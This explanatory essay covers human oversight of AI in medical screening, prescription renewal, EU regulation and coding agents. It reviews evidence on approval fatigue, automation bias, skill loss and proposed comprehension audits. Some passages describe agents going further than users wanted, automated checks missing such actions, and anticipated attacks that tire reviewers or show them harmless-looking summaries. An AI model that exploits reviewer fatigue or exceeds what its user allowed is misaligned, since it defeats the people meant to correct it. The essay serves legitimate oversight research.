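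The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, because a programme can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its standard but didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. It needed 100,000 women and two years of follow-up because these errors are so rare.

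This is much stronger evidence than a test on old scans, but it has limits. All the readings took place at one hospital unit, with one AI system and one make of scanner. The software both chose the number of readers and pointed out suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how safe it would be to reduce the number of readers without the software's other help. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. At least one radiologist read every scan, a condition Gommers stressed, according to AJMC (2026). The result therefore supports replacing two readers with one on low-risk scans, but the trial didn't test leaving scans unread by any radiologist. Many Swedish regions have already begun using the method.

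### Physicians who review afterwards

A physician can also check every case and spend less time on each. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested this with a Google system called g-AMIE. The AI interviews the patient but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checks each message and removes any such advice. The system then writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reads the write-up and the full conversation, edits the write-up, and either approves the message or arranges to see the patient.

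The researchers compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians who worked under the same restrictions. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, communicating by text. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's interviews, notes and proposed diagnoses more highly than the clinicians', and its cases also ended in better decisions after the supervising physician's review. Supervision took less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work.

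Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians, who are normally allowed to advise the patients they interview. Sixty scenarios are also far too few to assess safety. Even if none had ended in a dangerous decision, the upper bound on the rate would be 5%. In one example from the study, the AI's note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. An omission like this is hard to spot in a fluent summary, which is a good reason to give the physician the whole conversation. Review after the interview also suits only patients who can wait.

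### From full review to sampling in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. These limits rule out some of the most dangerous errors before anyone checks a case.

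The plan was to reduce checking in stages. Healthesystems reports that physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Physicians would then review only a sample, which Fortune (2026) puts at 10%. Fortune also says the first stage would cover 250 renewals in each category of medication, while other accounts say 250 patients in total. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug.

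Early results cover about five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. At those rates, the first 250 patients would produce about 180 recommendations and 16 disagreements. The disagreements may have ranged from trivial to dangerous, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether it is safe to stop reviewing every renewal. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent review. Physicians were still checking every renewal when Fierce Healthcare reported these results.

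Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence of safety. No dangerous renewals among 250 patients would put the upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals at 1.2%, and none among the first 1,250 would put it at 0.24%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that the system could serve tens of thousands of patients in its first year. At 20,000 renewals, a rate of 0.24% would mean 48 dangerous ones.

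Sampling 10% of renewals is enough to measure common errors, but it doesn't protect most patients. If two of 20,000 renewals were dangerous, the sample would have an 81% chance of missing both. Individual patients have to rely on the AI to escalate dangerous renewals, so physicians should oversample the riskiest drugs and the renewals that came closest to escalation.

A reviewer may also lack the facts needed to recognise an error. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. If the AI and the physician both rely on what the patient reports, they will both miss a kidney problem the patient forgot to mention, and the renewal will count as correct. The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah say the pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients'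 prescriptions?* (2026). Their knowledge would have been useful in deciding how many clean renewals each drug needs.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

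These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, it doesn't specify how many cases people must check, how long they should spend on each, whether they must check before the system acts, or how many errors they may miss. A provider could argue that one radiologist per low-risk scan, a physician's approval of every diagnosis, or a 10% sample of renewals is proportionate. A regulator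 could test such an argument by asking for the highest failure rate consistent with the provider's checks, and for evidence that the reviewers would have recognised a failure.

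## Do human overseers stay able to oversee?

A reviewer who can recognise an AI system's failures when the system is new may be less able to do so after a year of approving its work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in industrial plants, where machines had taken over routine control and people remained responsible for abnormal conditions. An operator who adjusts a chemical process by hand every day learns how it behaves. After automation, the same operator watches a controller that nearly always works, and has to handle the hardest cases when it fails without the daily practice that used to prepare them. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the problem remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

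### How agents wear down their reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that agents weaken oversight both within a working session and over months of use.

During a session, users have to judge each step the agent proposes while getting their own work done, and the plans, commands and explanations arrive faster than anyone can study them. Automation bias leads people to approve a wrong step because the agent proposed it, while approval fatigue leads them to approve it because they have seen so many requests that they have stopped reading. Approval fatigue can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant admitted to often approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

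People who delegate their work for months get less practice at gathering evidence and solving problems, skills they need to judge the agent's work. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer treats approval as a sign of good work and trains on it, training on hurried approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which in turn encourage more hurried approvals. They haven't observed this loop, but it resembles the experiment by Wen's team in which people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

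One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Some adaptation is already happening, though. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee agents from configuration and planning through verification. Someone who approves commands without reading them may still test the finished program carefully.

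### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people catch dangerous requests from a coding agent. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which they approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. An automated model that checks each action before it runs blocked 89% of them.

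| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Their rejection rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

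Engineers protecting their own work would probably do better than these testers, who had no project to lose. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have worked differently from the others, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default for many customers.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most permission requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and people may reject some plans as a matter of taste. Still, the contrast suggests that people pay more attention when asked about the direction of the work than when asked to approve another command. Among users, 62% have turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder reports that people give the agent more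 freedom as they gain experience, which could reflect justified trust as well as fatigue.

Reviewers may not know that their attention has lapsed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded the gaze and physiological signals of 36 people who programmed with an agent, and found that participants' sense of how vigilant they were differed from their actual vigilance. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they need a break. Attackers could also exploit these lapses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

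### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. It combined 370 results published between January 2020 and June 2023 using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse.

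| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| – when creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| – when people alone outperform AI | +0.46 |
| – when AI alone outperforms people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help, but the combination was often less accurate than the AI alone. In one experiment, an AI classified pictures of birds with 73% accuracy, people with 81%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, human review will improve accuracy less as models get better,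 even if reviewers stay as skilled as they are now.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most human oversight works. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. But the results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. All the experiments predate today's agents, and they measured overall performance and weren't designed to detect rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a disaster.

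### Do people lose the skills they need?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help prevents people from learning. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with an unfamiliar software library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations) and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that reviewers need. People without AI made more mistakes while programming and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

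Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Two others, who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

People also understand their own programs less well when AI has helped to write them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers solve one small programming task alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them.

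| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming, but screen recordings showed no obvious increase in how much they checked the result. More than half gave their understanding of the two programs the same rating. Someone who supervises an agent has neither written the code nor put it together, so they are probably closer to the last row. The programs were very short, and several participants expected the difference to grow with larger ones.

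Neither experiment followed experienced people long enough to see whether they lost existing skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning but not at the scale of real use, while usage records have that scale but don't show what people learn. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI can interfere with learning, but only weak evidence that it is already eroding skills across a profession.

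### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking directly whether researchers at AI laboratories still understand what their agents build. In a comprehension audit, an independent expert questions the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

An audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method. A contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs, and the people who directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important, new or show signs of trouble, such as a rising volume of code with few review comments. Ideally, the auditors are outsiders who work inside the laboratory for months and know the subject as well as the researchers.

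The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting of about 90 minutes at short notice so that nobody can study for it. Team members may use software to find and display their work, but AI may not analyse it or answer for them. The examiner needs to watch for violations, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

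| Understanding required | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team did the work |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why the AI model behaves as it does internally |

Each important aspect needs at least one team member who understands it well enough. The standard for understanding a model's internal workings is low because nobody in the field can fully explain them.

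A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the laboratory has to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory has to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Managers may not punish individuals for a failure.

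Bodkin and colleagues give the example of a fictional team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. When an auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, the team leader says the software leaves that run out of the ranking. In fact, the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a version that never finished its tests could win. Every change to the software had passed its tests and had a human reviewer, but nobody on the team knew how this part worked.

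A small number of audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, the chance is 58%, so auditors can't rely on random selection to find the one safety-critical component that nobody understands.

### Review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining human attention in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per line as in early 2024 on changes with no detected AI use, and 36% as many on changes with detected AI use.

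The share of changes that got any human review held up better, staying at about 80% for changes without detected AI use. It was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more active contributors. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share was much lower and fell from about half to under 30%.

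If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of their earlier rate, close to what happened. The decline may reflect a fixed amount of human attention spread over more code. The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is less reliable, because many AI tools leave no trace and some of the "other" changes probably contained AI-written code too.

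### Keeping reviewers alert

The simplest remedy is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers more requests can make a system less safe, because a reviewer on the three-hundredth request will approve a dangerous action they would have caught among five. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, if reviewers reject 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired, a short list catches more than a long one provided it includes at least 30% of the dangerous commands from the long one. Anthropic didn't test this directly, since it compared people with an automated check and not with people who saw fewer requests.

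Its evidence from real use also favours automated checks. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because the sessions weren't randomly assigned and a model graded the harm.

The check's mistakes suggest that users should still be asked whether they approved a risky action, which they can answer in seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

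Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and having reviewers who miss one take a break, switch tasks or get more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it doesn't show that expecting them makes people more careful. A company would also need many planted errors, because a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still be missing up to 26% of errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. That reviewer may also have learned to recognise the planted ones.

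The decline during Anthropic's sessions indirectly supports breaks and rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, though they present no trial of their own. The drawback of rotation is that a fresh reviewer is more alert but doesn't know the project, and people in Oertel and colleagues' experiment found far fewer errors in code they hadn't seen before. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record an opinion before they see the AI's, but this didn't prevent confirmation bias when Recchia and colleagues tried it.

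Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But naming a responsible person does not necessarily make them feel responsible, and it is unfair to blame someone for a system they could not control. The audits therefore put the consequences on the organisation and protect the individuals.

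### Should the person stay?

Comprehension audits would use a lot of expert time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the laboratory's staff 150 hours, excluding setup. The demand on researchers is small, but each audit would take the auditors about 45 hours. Few people are both qualified to question leading AI researchers and independent of the companies that employ them. The auditors would also have to agree with each other on at least 90% of ratings, which is ambitious given that the professionals in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time. Nobody had tried the audits when the proposal appeared in October 2026.

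A team can also understand its work and still make bad decisions. In a second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again, and publishes the normal-looking second result without finding the cause. The engineer can explain all this but can't justify discarding the first result. The team passes the audit, with advice to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues defend this leniency by arguing that people will hide mistakes if admitting them means failing. That is sensible for an audit of understanding, but it means a pass is not evidence that the work is sound.

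The most serious objection is that some decisions would be better without a person. The meta-analysis and Anthropic's experiment both support this for tasks where the AI is the better judge. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. Tired human reviewers don't meet that standard either, so the reply doesn't justify keeping people who approve nearly everything.

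There are better reasons to keep people involved in consequential decisions. An automated check may share blind spots with the agent it supervises, especially when both come from the same developer. It can also stop working without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The evidence therefore supports letting a tested automated check handle routine approvals and giving people fewer, more important decisions. But Bainbridge warned about this arrangement because it leaves people the difficult cases and removes their everyday practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, working without the chatbot took 70% longer, so a company has to count that practice as part of the cost of oversight.
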